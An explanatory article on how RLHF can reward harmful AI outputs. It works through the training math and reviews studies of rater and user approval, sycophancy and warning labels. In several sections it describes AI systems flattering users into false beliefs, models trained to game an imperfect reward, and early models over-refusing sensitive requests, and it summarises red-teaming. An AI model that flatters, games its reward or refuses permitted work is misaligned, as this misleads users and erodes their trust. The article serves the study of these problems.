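# Human feedback that rewards harmful AI outputs: why raters and users approve of harm they can see

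## How approval becomes training, and what visible harm means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to teach qualities that nobody can write as a formula, like tact or knowing when to decline a request. People indicate which answers they like, and training makes similar answers more common.

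People sometimes approve of an answer that will hurt someone, even when the harm is in plain view. A user who asks for a cruel message and gets a well-written one may well press the thumbs-up, and in the training data that click looks exactly like a click for a good soup recipe. Anyone who wants to know whether a large body of feedback rewards harm therefore has to work out why people approved. The remedy also depends on the reason, since correcting inattention will do little about indifference and probably less about loyalty to one's own side. Researchers who study retrospective voting, in which people judge incumbents on their record, face much the same puzzle when voters re-elect officials they know to be corrupt.

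### From a judgement to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and train it to answer questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. A higher number means people are more likely to prefer the answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

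Much of the data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. The preferences usually come from raters, whom a developer or a data company pays to judge answers under written instructions. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners.

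User feedback comes from people using the model for their own purposes, and it is usually a single click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained the company's chatbot on such clicks. Users can attach a heart to an answer. The team labelled a large sample of answers by whether they had received a heart, trained a reward model to predict the chance of one, and then optimised the chatbot against that prediction together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The team used hearts because annotators who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Other developers use clicks less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, uses its thumbs-up model only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

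Raters and users can approve of the same harmful answer for different reasons, because they have different things at stake. A user gets any benefit from the answer and may have to live with its consequences. A rater may also have written the prompt, but seldom has to act on the answer and gets little besides pay for judging it.

Lambert writes, in an edition of September 2026, that AI now provides much of the feedback alongside human judgements, and that the exact balance at the leading companies is unknown. But those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, so its faults still matter.

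The standard way of turning preference pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that a given split of opinion implies:

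r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose A is a harmful answer, B is a harmless one, and 60% of the judgements favour A. The gap between their scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. A 90% majority would give a gap of about 2.2. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible across many pairs at once.

Reducing raters' judgments to that number loses a lot of information. Lambert describes an early project in which raters marked the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, and developers then reduced the marks to wins and losses. The score is also relative. A rater who faces two harmful answers has to choose one, so the choice is not evidence that the rater prefers harm. Only a pair with one harmful answer and one harmless answer can directly show that preference.

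The reward model also doesn't capture the reason for the choice. A gap of 0.405 may come from people who saw the harm and didn't mind it or from people who saw nothing wrong, and the resulting model is the same. Casper and colleagues make the general point that the reward model learns from human approval, not from a true rating of what is desirable, and that optimisation can exploit the difference.

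### From a score to a changed model

A gap of 0.405 sounds harmless enough. Whether it is depends on how hard the developers optimise.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the one they started with. They do this because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximise its score gives bad answers that score well. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original and gives the reward less influence.

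This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. For each possible answer,

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two possible answers Z drops out, and the odds of the harmful answer against the harmless one are multiplied by exp(gap / β).

Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap of 0.405 by 0.1 gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 57.7. Training multiplies the odds by this factor, raising them to 57.7 to 9, or roughly 6.4 to 1. The model then gives the harmful answer about 86% of the time, although four in ten judgements went against it.

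The result is very sensitive to both inputs. The table shows the new rate of the harmful answer for other splits of opinion, all with a starting rate of 10%.

| Judgements favouring the harmful answer | New rate, β = 1 | New rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 10.4% | 14% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |
| 70% | 21% | 99.8% |

In the top row, a modest majority dislikes the harmful answer, and the same training process almost eliminates it. Optimisation amplifies whichever preference the feedback favours, and has no bias towards harm of its own. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which preferences split 51 to 49 and there is no penalty. The best-scoring policy is then to give the majority's answer every time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where training almost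 erases a minority view.

(Readers who go to the sources should watch the notation. Some papers, among them *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), use β for the strength of optimisation, so that a large β there corresponds to a small one here.)

The two-answer case is a simplification, because a real model can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt, some harmful and most not, with scores that vary within each group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats this general case. The paper is about sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including harmfulness. Under light optimisation, harmful answers become more common if their average score is higher than that of the harmless ones. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, this happens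 when the log-odds of preferring the harmful answer, averaged over pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer, are positive.

The effect of light optimisation depends on the average log-odds that people prefer the harmful answer, not on how many pairs it wins. Suppose there are ten equally likely pairs, and in nine of them 60% of people prefer the harmful answer. Those nine contribute 9 × 0.405, or about 3.65. If the harm in the tenth is appalling and only 2% prefer it, that pair contributes ln(0.02/0.98), or about −3.89. The total is slightly negative, so light optimisation would make harm a little rarer even though the harmful answer won nine of the ten comparisons. An auditor who reports only the share of pairs it won could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Heavy optimisation can make harm more common even where harmful answers score worse on average, because a few with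 very high scores can come to dominate the output.

The effect also depends on how often the original model gives the harmful answer. At β = 0.1 and a 60% preference for that answer, training raises its rate from 1% to about 37%, but from 0.01% to only about 0.6%.

The formula also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and Shapira and colleagues further assume unlimited comparison data. Real training achieves neither, so the 86% is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum and so creates the same pressure.

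Some developers use a blunter method in which they generate several answers, score them all and keep the best. If there are only two possible answers and the harmful one scores higher, it is chosen whenever it appears among the candidates. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, so a 51% preference for the harmful answer has the same effect as a 90% preference. If the model originally gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, this method selects it 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with sixteen.

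### Visible harm

Approval affects training in the same way whether or not people knew what they were approving, but the right response to their approval of harmful outputs depends mostly on whether they knew.

Visible harm is harm that the person giving feedback could recognise from the output and the context at the time. For example, a landlord asks an AI to advertise a flat without mentioning the damp in the bedroom, gets a charming advertisement, and presses the thumbs-up. The landlord could recognise the harm to the future tenant from the request alone.

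Unrecognised harm is harm that is present in an output but that the person giving feedback doesn't notice. For example, a user asks how to remove a stubborn bathroom stain, and the answer suggests using bleach together with an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, but the user doesn't know that, finds the answer clear and quick, and approves it.

Some harm is impossible to foresee. For example, an answer might recommend a brand of hummus for a packed lunch a week before the maker recalls it for contamination. Even a careful expert could not have known to mark the answer down, so the approval should not count as a failure of the feedback.

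The definitions of visible and unrecognised harm necessarily overlap, because "visible" describes what a person could have seen and "unrecognised" describes what they did not see. A tired rater on the ninetieth example of the day can miss something stated plainly on the screen. A finding that people approved of visible harm therefore does not show that they approved of it knowingly unless there is separate evidence that they noticed it.

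Whether a harm is visible also depends on who reads the answer. A pharmacist will recognize a dangerous dose that most people would miss. Users know things about their own lives that no rater can know, such as whether they take a medicine that the answer recommends stopping. A rater's instructions may list harms that a user would never think of. The same answer can therefore contain harm that is visible to one of them and not the other, so calling a harm "visible" makes little sense without saying to whom.

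### A rule for why people approve

It helps to have a simple sum for sorting the possible reasons. The approval rule below is this reference's own device, not a published result, and its numbers are invented for illustration. A person approves of an output when

b + g > v × (d × harm to self + a × harm to others)

The left side contains the reasons to approve. The immediate gain, b, is whatever the person gets straight away, such as a finished task, a pleasant feeling, or, for a rater, the satisfaction of having followed the instructions. Group loyalty, g, is the support an output gets, beyond its merits, because its source or content belongs to the person's own side. The right side is the harm as the person feels it. The chance that the person notices the harm is v, the weight they give to later harm is d, and the weight they give to harm to other people is a. Someone who cared about next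 year as much as today, and about strangers as much as themselves, would have d and a equal to 1.

Take an output with an immediate gain of 3 and no group loyalty involved. The harm is certain to be noticed, so v = 1. It will do 4 units of harm to the user, who counts later harm at half weight (d = 0.5), and 10 units to other people, whom the user counts at a twentieth (a = 0.05). The felt cost is

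1 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.05 × 10) = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

That is less than 3, so the user approves of an output that does 14 units of harm, despite noticing all of it. The user need not be malicious or stupid. Giving the future half weight is a fairly common failing, and even if the harm to others doubled to 20, the total harm as the user weighs it would only equal the gain.

Who bears the harm makes a large difference. If all 14 units of harm fell on the user, the user would feel it as 7 and reject the output. If it all fell on strangers, the user would feel it as 0.7. A paid rater is nearly always in the second situation, because the user harmed by the answer is a stranger to the rater. Instructions that tell raters to mark down harm are in effect an attempt to raise *a*.

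The rule connects to the Bradley–Terry model if we treat the surplus of gain over felt harm as a score and assume that the units match. The harmful output has a surplus of 0.5. If a harmless alternative has a surplus of 0.1, the gap of 0.4 gives almost exactly the 60% preference that took the harmful answer from 10% to 86%, so mild, half-reluctant approval is enough to produce that shift.

The rule mainly helps separate cases that look alike in the data. In each row below, the output does 4 units of harm to the user and 10 to others, and the user presses the thumbs-up.

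| What happened | b | g | v | d | a | Gain plus loyalty | Felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user missed the harm | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The user noticed and accepted it | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The user noticed and excused it out of loyalty | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.5 |

The user in the top row has the best values, giving full weight to harm to anyone, and is the only one who would change their mind and reject the output if someone pointed out the harm. The user in the bottom row would have rejected the same output from a neutral source, since the gain of 1 is smaller than the loss of 2.5.

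The rule is crude. It leaves out chance, mood and the possibility that some harms are unacceptable whatever the gain. It also has to be applied separately to people who noticed the harm and people who did not, because averaging over a whole pool, with v as the share who notice, can give the wrong prediction. Suppose a quarter of a pool notice, and d and a equal 1 for everyone. The three quarters who saw nothing wrong will approve, but the average felt harm is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which is more than 3 and so predicts disapproval.

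An ordinary thumbs-up shows only which side of the inequality was larger, and an ordinary preference pair shows only which answer had the bigger surplus. Collecting more of either will never separate the terms, but other kinds of evidence can each isolate one of them.

The natural evidence for v is a harm label, a judgement of harmfulness that people record separately from their preference between answers. The label has to come from the same person who gave the preference, because an expert's label shows that the harm was there but not whether the user saw it. Even the user's own label may overstate v, since being asked about harm prompts people to look for it.

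Researchers can isolate the gain b by holding the harm fixed and changing the reward for approving, for instance by having raters judge the same answers under different instructions or pay, or by comparing two equally harmful answers that differ in usefulness. They can isolate a by keeping the output and the size of the harm the same and changing whether the user or a stranger suffers it. To test for loyalty, they can present the same words as coming from the person's own side and then from the other. Elections allow a similar comparison on a large scale, because voters judge comparable wrongdoing by politicians of their own party and of rival parties.

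The weight on later harm, d, is harder to isolate. The obvious evidence is a hindsight rating, which people give after learning what following the answer led to or seeing a simulation of it. If approval drops, they may have discounted the future in their first rating, but they may equally have failed to foresee the harm. In the second case, hindsight changed v, and the drop is not evidence about d. Researchers can separate the two explanations only if people also know about the later harm when they give the first rating.

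## Checking whether people noticed the harm

The first term to estimate in the approval rule is v, the chance that the person noticed the harm. If they didn't notice it, we can't learn from their approval how much they care about their own future or about other people.

In the largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They then checked whether users had rated those conversations better or worse than others.

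### What the Claude study measured

The study distinguishes three ways a conversation could harm the user. Reality distortion potential means the AI could give the user false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. Value judgement distortion potential means the user hands moral judgements over to the AI, such as whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential means the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. A typical case is someone who has the AI write every message to a romantic interest and sends them unchanged.

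The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users valued or what they did next. A conversation could therefore count as potentially harmful even if the user lost nothing, such as when someone asked for a break-up message and got exactly what they wanted to say.

The researchers began with 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about people who ask for help in hurting someone else. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. That is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale, because a one-level error can move a conversation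 from "mild" into the "moderate or severe" group whose ratings the researchers analysed.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

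Users had usually asked for the verdict or script they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and they rarely pushed back on the reply. In the approval rule, these answers had a large immediate gain b because they gave people what they had come for.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened, which the paper calls "actualised" distortion. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in about 48 of every 100,000 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 18. The classifier found no distorted value judgements in this sample. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

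### How users rated those conversations

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher positivity rate than the baseline for all rated conversations. The rate was also above the baseline when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had apparently acted or made value judgements against their own values.

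The high ratings for potential distortion are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues argue that the ratings would have been lower if users had found the potential for distortion both noticeable and unpleasant. That seems right, but users may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed and not minded. In many cases there may have been no harm to notice.

The result for false beliefs is much better evidence that v was low. Nobody can hold a belief while seeing that it is false, so a user who now believes in an imaginary plot has no reason to mark the conversation down. In the December sample, most users who showed signs of distorted beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. For this kind of harm, collecting more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the same people would only add approval.

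The low ratings from users who had acted against their values don't show that people who act on bad advice generally come to see the harm. The researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message that the AI had drafted, and people who complain about a conversation tend to give it a thumbs-down. Users who followed a script and were happy with the outcome, or who regretted it in silence, would not have counted as cases. The ratings do show that a thumbs-down can reflect harm to the user once the user has recognised it, but, like other hindsight ratings, they can't establish whether the user saw the risk beforehand.

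The comparison with the baseline has other problems. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might reward a useful answer that came long before the harmful one. The study also didn't measure how the same users would have rated an answer that pushed back, and some might have liked it better. Users who already trust Claude may be more likely both to let it make decisions for them and to rate it highly, so the distortion may not have caused the approval. Anthropic also expects people who leave ratings to over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly. The mix of topics is less likely to explain the approval, since the researchers found the same pattern in every domain.

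### Whether the reward model favoured these answers

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would push Claude towards the same behaviour.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a harmful reply. They told a smaller model to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew a harmful reply from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these under normal conditions, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported the distortion. The researchers looked at which replies the reward model would pick from larger and larger sets of candidates.

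Picking the highest-scoring reply barely changed the rate of distorting replies. Choosing the best of 32 candidates magnifies even a slight but consistent preference, so this result means that, averaged over the 360 prompts, the scores had little to do with whether a reply supported distortion. That is more reassuring than the raw thumbs ratings, which favoured conversations of this kind. It also means that training against this reward model would do little to remove the behaviour.

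On some prompts, the reward model scored the distorting reply higher. In one, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten by early afternoon and begs the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The first scored 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap implies that 73% of people would prefer the order. In another example, about a toddler's tantrum, the distorting reply scored 1.246 and the other 0.559, which implies that 67% would prefer the distorting reply.

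Telling a hungry person to eat does no obvious harm. The classifier counts the directive reply as supporting distortion because it bypasses the user's own judgement, but a user who has just asked to be told what to do could reasonably disagree. The researchers also found that their grader was noisy and sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently because one had added a phrase like "you know best". The flat result may therefore be partly because many of the "harmful" answers in the test set did no harm.

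### What a user could have noticed

Sycophancy was the most common route to distorted beliefs in the Claude study. It can be hard to notice because the answer itself may show no sign of it. An AI's opinion that a plan is good looks much the same whether the AI would have said so to anyone or only to the person who proposed it.

In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models neutral questions about 600 everyday topics, such as whether cleaning up after pets is good or bad. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in a new conversation, they stated the opposite preference without arguing for it and asked again. Depending on the model, between 5% and 56% of the new answers reversed the original verdict.

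The researchers then tried to identify the reversals from the text of the answer alone. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random sycophantic answer above a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Two small language models, simply asked to judge the answers, averaged 59% and 54%. The best classifier the researchers trained averaged 70%, and the classifiers did worse on answers from models not included in their training data.

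Real users have an easier task in some ways. They can remember what they asked, and Jiang and colleagues had removed the most obvious clues by instructing the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of an answer. But the experiment identified a reversal by comparing the model's answer with its answer to a neutral question, and ordinary users never see that second answer.

Some users check for sycophancy by comparing answers. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The easiest sign for users to spot was the flattery itself, such as an answer that opens by calling a routine question "beautiful". One user tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak start-up ideas and found that it endorsed them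 all. Users also put the same prompt to rival chatbots, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, pretended to be somebody else, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed.

All these methods except spotting the flattery take effort, and people seldom make that effort unless they are already suspicious. Planting a flaw in a business plan also requires knowing what a flaw looks like. The person most at risk sincerely believes in a bad plan and knows of no flaw to plant. ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed, and the user abandoned it after learning that the chatbot was inclined to please. Any thumbs-up the user gave before then would have been sincere.

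Jiang and colleagues cite the Reddit study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. The study can't establish that or provide an estimate of v for users in general, because it collected posts about sycophancy, and people who write such posts have already noticed it.

Noshin and colleagues found that some people recognise the flattery and want it anyway. These users valued it during mental distress, after trauma, or when they had nobody else to talk to. One, who claimed to work in mental health, described ChatGPT's validation as healing. Another compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the accepting attitude that the psychologist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. The researchers estimated that about 10.0% of the discussion was positive and about 9.5% negative. These estimates are rough because they come from word lists, which are poor at recognising sarcasm,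 but they don't suggest unanimous disapproval.

Many of these users would probably deny that they were accepting a harm. They noticed the flattery and thought it was good for them. An auditor who asks only whether an answer was flattering would therefore count them as having noticed a harm, even though they didn't think there was one.

### Whether warnings help

If people approve because they miss the harm, one remedy is to warn them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI.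 A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The table compares each of the other two with no label, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentioned harm |
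|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the significant effects are small. A d of −0.18 puts the average person who saw the warning at roughly the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label.

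Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably changing its influence on them. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning shifted people's belief that they were in the right by −0.09, close to the −0.11 shift in their trust in the chatbot's performance, though only the shift in trust was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the shift in belief runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so the experiment could have missed a reduction of 0.15, the size the researchers had decided beforehand was the smallest worth caring about. The result for repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, because its interval excludes an improvement of 0.15.

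A general warning is also a poor way to make a particular harm visible. Someone who reads that a chatbot may flatter people still has to decide whether it is flattering them about their current quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that others are susceptible but think they aren't. If so, the banner hardly raised v for the advice they were reading, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone pointed out exactly what was wrong with that advice.

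Their other suggestion is that sycophancy may work through participants' feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, which the warnings did not reduce. This is more worrying, because people might recognize the flattery and still be swayed by it, in which case making the harm visible might not solve the problem.

In the same experiment, the strongest warning lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answers (d = −0.14) but did not clearly change what they believed about the conflict. Ratings can fall simply because people have become warier of the source, so a fall after a warning does not prove that anyone has recognised a harm.

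### Separating unnoticed from accepted harm

An auditor can start by looking for regret, which may already be recorded in stored conversations. Phrases like "I should have listened to my own intuition" can identify topics on which people approve of answers and later regret following them. Relationship advice is a sensible place to look because, in separate work on people who sought guidance from Claude, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic also halved the rate in relationship conversations from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so old conversations may be a poor guide to current models. An auditor can't estimate v from regret, because it is rare, it comes late, and people who still believe something false don't express it.

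To estimate v, the auditor can ask people who have just rated an AI output to name any harm it might do. They should reply in their own words, because a list of options would reveal the harm. A reply should count only if it names the actual harm, and some of the outputs should be harmless, to identify people who report harm in everything.

The auditor can then point out the harm and ask for a second rating. This sets v to about 1 and ideally leaves the other terms of the approval rule unchanged. People who approved only because they missed the harm should change their rating, while people who don't object to the harm should keep theirs.

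In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 people choose between a harmful and a harmless answer, and 800 prefer the harmful one. When the auditor asks those 800 about possible harms, 200 name the real one and 600 don't. The auditor randomly splits each of these two groups in half, then tells one half about the harm and the other, in an equally serious tone, about a trivial flaw such as a clumsy sentence. Then everyone chooses again.

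| Answer to the first question | Switched after hearing of the harm | Switched after hearing of a trivial flaw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not name the harm (600 people) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 points |
| Named the harm (200 people) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 points |

The trivial flaw shows how many people switch after any criticism, or because their choices are inconsistent. Subtracting these people leaves 360 of the 600 (60%) who chose the harmful answer because they had not seen the harm. Another 180 (30%) had also missed it but kept their choice once they knew. Of the 200 who had named the harm, 170 (85%) kept their choice.

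Based on the naming question alone, inattention would have seemed to explain 600 of the 800 choices. The second rating reduces that to about 360. The 180 people who missed the harm and then didn't mind it are easy to misclassify, because their first answers look the same as those of people who would have objected. Better instructions or clearer labels might help them notice the harm but wouldn't change their preference.

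The same numbers can also give a rough estimate of whether making the harm visible would be enough to change the trained model. About 370 choices depended on the harm going unmentioned, the 360 above plus those of 5% of the people who had named it. Without those, 430 of the 1,000 people would still favour the harmful answer, assuming that the 200 who preferred the harmless one kept their choice. If the model starts at 10% and β is 0.1, as before, training on the original 80% majority would make it give the harmful answer almost every time. With 43% in favour, it would do so about 0.7% of the time. But if the difference in the first row had been 40 points instead of 60, 55% of people would still favour the harmful answer, and training would raise the model's rate to about 45%. The developers would then need to address people's reasons for accepting the harm.

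People who stand by their choice may not believe the harm is real. A user who believes in an imaginary plot will probably reject the correction, and someone who finds flattery healing will deny that it hurts them. The auditor should therefore also ask whether they believe the harm would happen, and count those who say no separately because they disagree about the facts. Others may believe the harm would happen but excuse it because the answer favours their own side. A second rating can't distinguish them from people who are simply indifferent to the harm.

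Some people will also repeat their first choice to seem consistent, which would make harm look more accepted than it is. The auditor can check for this by telling a new group about the harm before they rate, much as information campaigns tell some voters about an official's misconduct before they vote. Paid raters may instead take the correction as a hint about what their employer wants and change their rating even if their opinion hasn't changed, which would make harm look less accepted than it is.

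## What paid raters are told and paid to reward

A paid rater can notice a harm, dislike it and still mark the harmful answer as better. The instructions may put something else ahead of avoiding harm, or the pay may be too low to make a careful judgement worth the time. In the approval rule, instructions and pay both work mainly through the immediate gain b. An auditor who hasn't seen the instructions could easily think that a rater who is following them doesn't care about the harm.

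### Helpfulness first

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests before it released ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, reports that contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

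OpenAI used different priorities to train the models and to evaluate them. A contractor who ranked a useful but harmful answer first was following the instructions when labeling training data, but would usually have been making a mistake in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues print only the evaluation instructions, so the exact wording of the instructions used to collect the training data is unknown. Even the evaluation instructions allowed some harm. Raters were to prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This is a sensible way to judge harm to the user, but it works poorly for harm to other people.

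These contractors were probably better than most people at noticing harmful content, at least if it was toxic, sexual or violent. OpenAI had screened them for how well they flagged such material and ranked answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its own researchers on each task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the "extension" model, in which raters stand in for the designers' own judgement. Raters chosen and instructed this way may see a harm and still rank the answer highly because the designers have asked for helpfulness.

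OpenAI's rating form could have shown how often contractors preferred answers they knew were harmful. Before ranking the answers, contractors answered yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether it gave harmful advice. A contractor who ticked "gives harmful advice" and then ranked that answer first had almost certainly noticed the harm. The questions changed during the project, so the record is incomplete, but a count of these cases would still be informative.

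### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Anthropic went further and asked some of its raters to choose the more harmful of two replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this task, called red-teaming, in which raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. In a separate task, raters asked the model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers collected about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons and 118,000 helpfulness comparisons.

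In this dataset, red-teamers chose the more harmful reply as a way of reporting it, though their choices look like enthusiasm for harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, explains that the reward model learns to give that reply a lower score.

Even in the helpfulness task, the longer instructions said that the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely decline highly inappropriate requests. They also told raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if both replies had serious problems, and the researchers left the weakest preferences out of the data. This partly solves the problem of raters having to pick between two bad answers.

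The red-teaming design had an unexpected side effect at an earlier stage of the project, when many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame this partly on raters having picked only the worse reply. The data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it, while a flat "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and scored well.

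In early versions of the task, Anthropic instead asked red-teamers to provoke the model and then choose the *less* harmful reply. Some raters found it confusing to pursue harm and reward its absence in the same conversation, which led to errors in the data. A few of the harmful choices in datasets collected this way may therefore come from raters who forgot which reply they were meant to choose.

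### One ranking or two

When raters give a single overall preference, they have to decide how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness, and the data doesn't record the weight they chose. Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's tree blocks the light and asks how to kill it without anyone finding out. A rater sees four answers and privately scores each for helpfulness and harm. The numbers are invented, and each overall score is the helpfulness score minus some weight times the harm score.

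| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Overall, weight 0.25 | Overall, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. How to poison the tree undetected | 9 | 9 | 6.75 | 0 |
| B. How to cut its roots from the user's side, with a warning that it may die | 7 | 5 | 5.75 | 2 |
| C. How to ask the neighbour to prune it, and who can mediate | 5 | 1 | 4.75 | 4 |
| D. "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking for helpfulness is A, B, C, D, and the ranking for harmlessness is the reverse, so the two disagree on all six pairs. At a weight of 0.25, the overall ranking is the same as the helpfulness ranking. Nobody could tell from the overall ranking whether the rater cared little about the harm or had followed an instruction to put helpfulness first.

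At a weight of 1, the ranking becomes C, B, D, A. The poisoning advice is now last, but cutting the roots still ranks above the refusal. So a rater who takes harm seriously can still prefer a harmful answer to a harmless but useless one. At any weight above 4, the refusal comes first, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic's early models.

Separate labels keep this information. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset associated with the training method in *Safe RLHF* (2023), records separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, report that it has about 83,400 annotated question-and-answer pairs, with further labels for the type and severity of harm. BeaverTails, a related dataset from the PKU-SafeRLHF researchers, also separates the two judgements. Developers can then choose how much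 weight to give each, and change it later without collecting new preferences.

An auditor has to know whether a column records helpfulness or overall preference. In a dataset of this kind, raters who mark poisoning the tree as the more helpful answer are judging only that the advice would work. An auditor who mistook this for their overall preference would think the raters callous.

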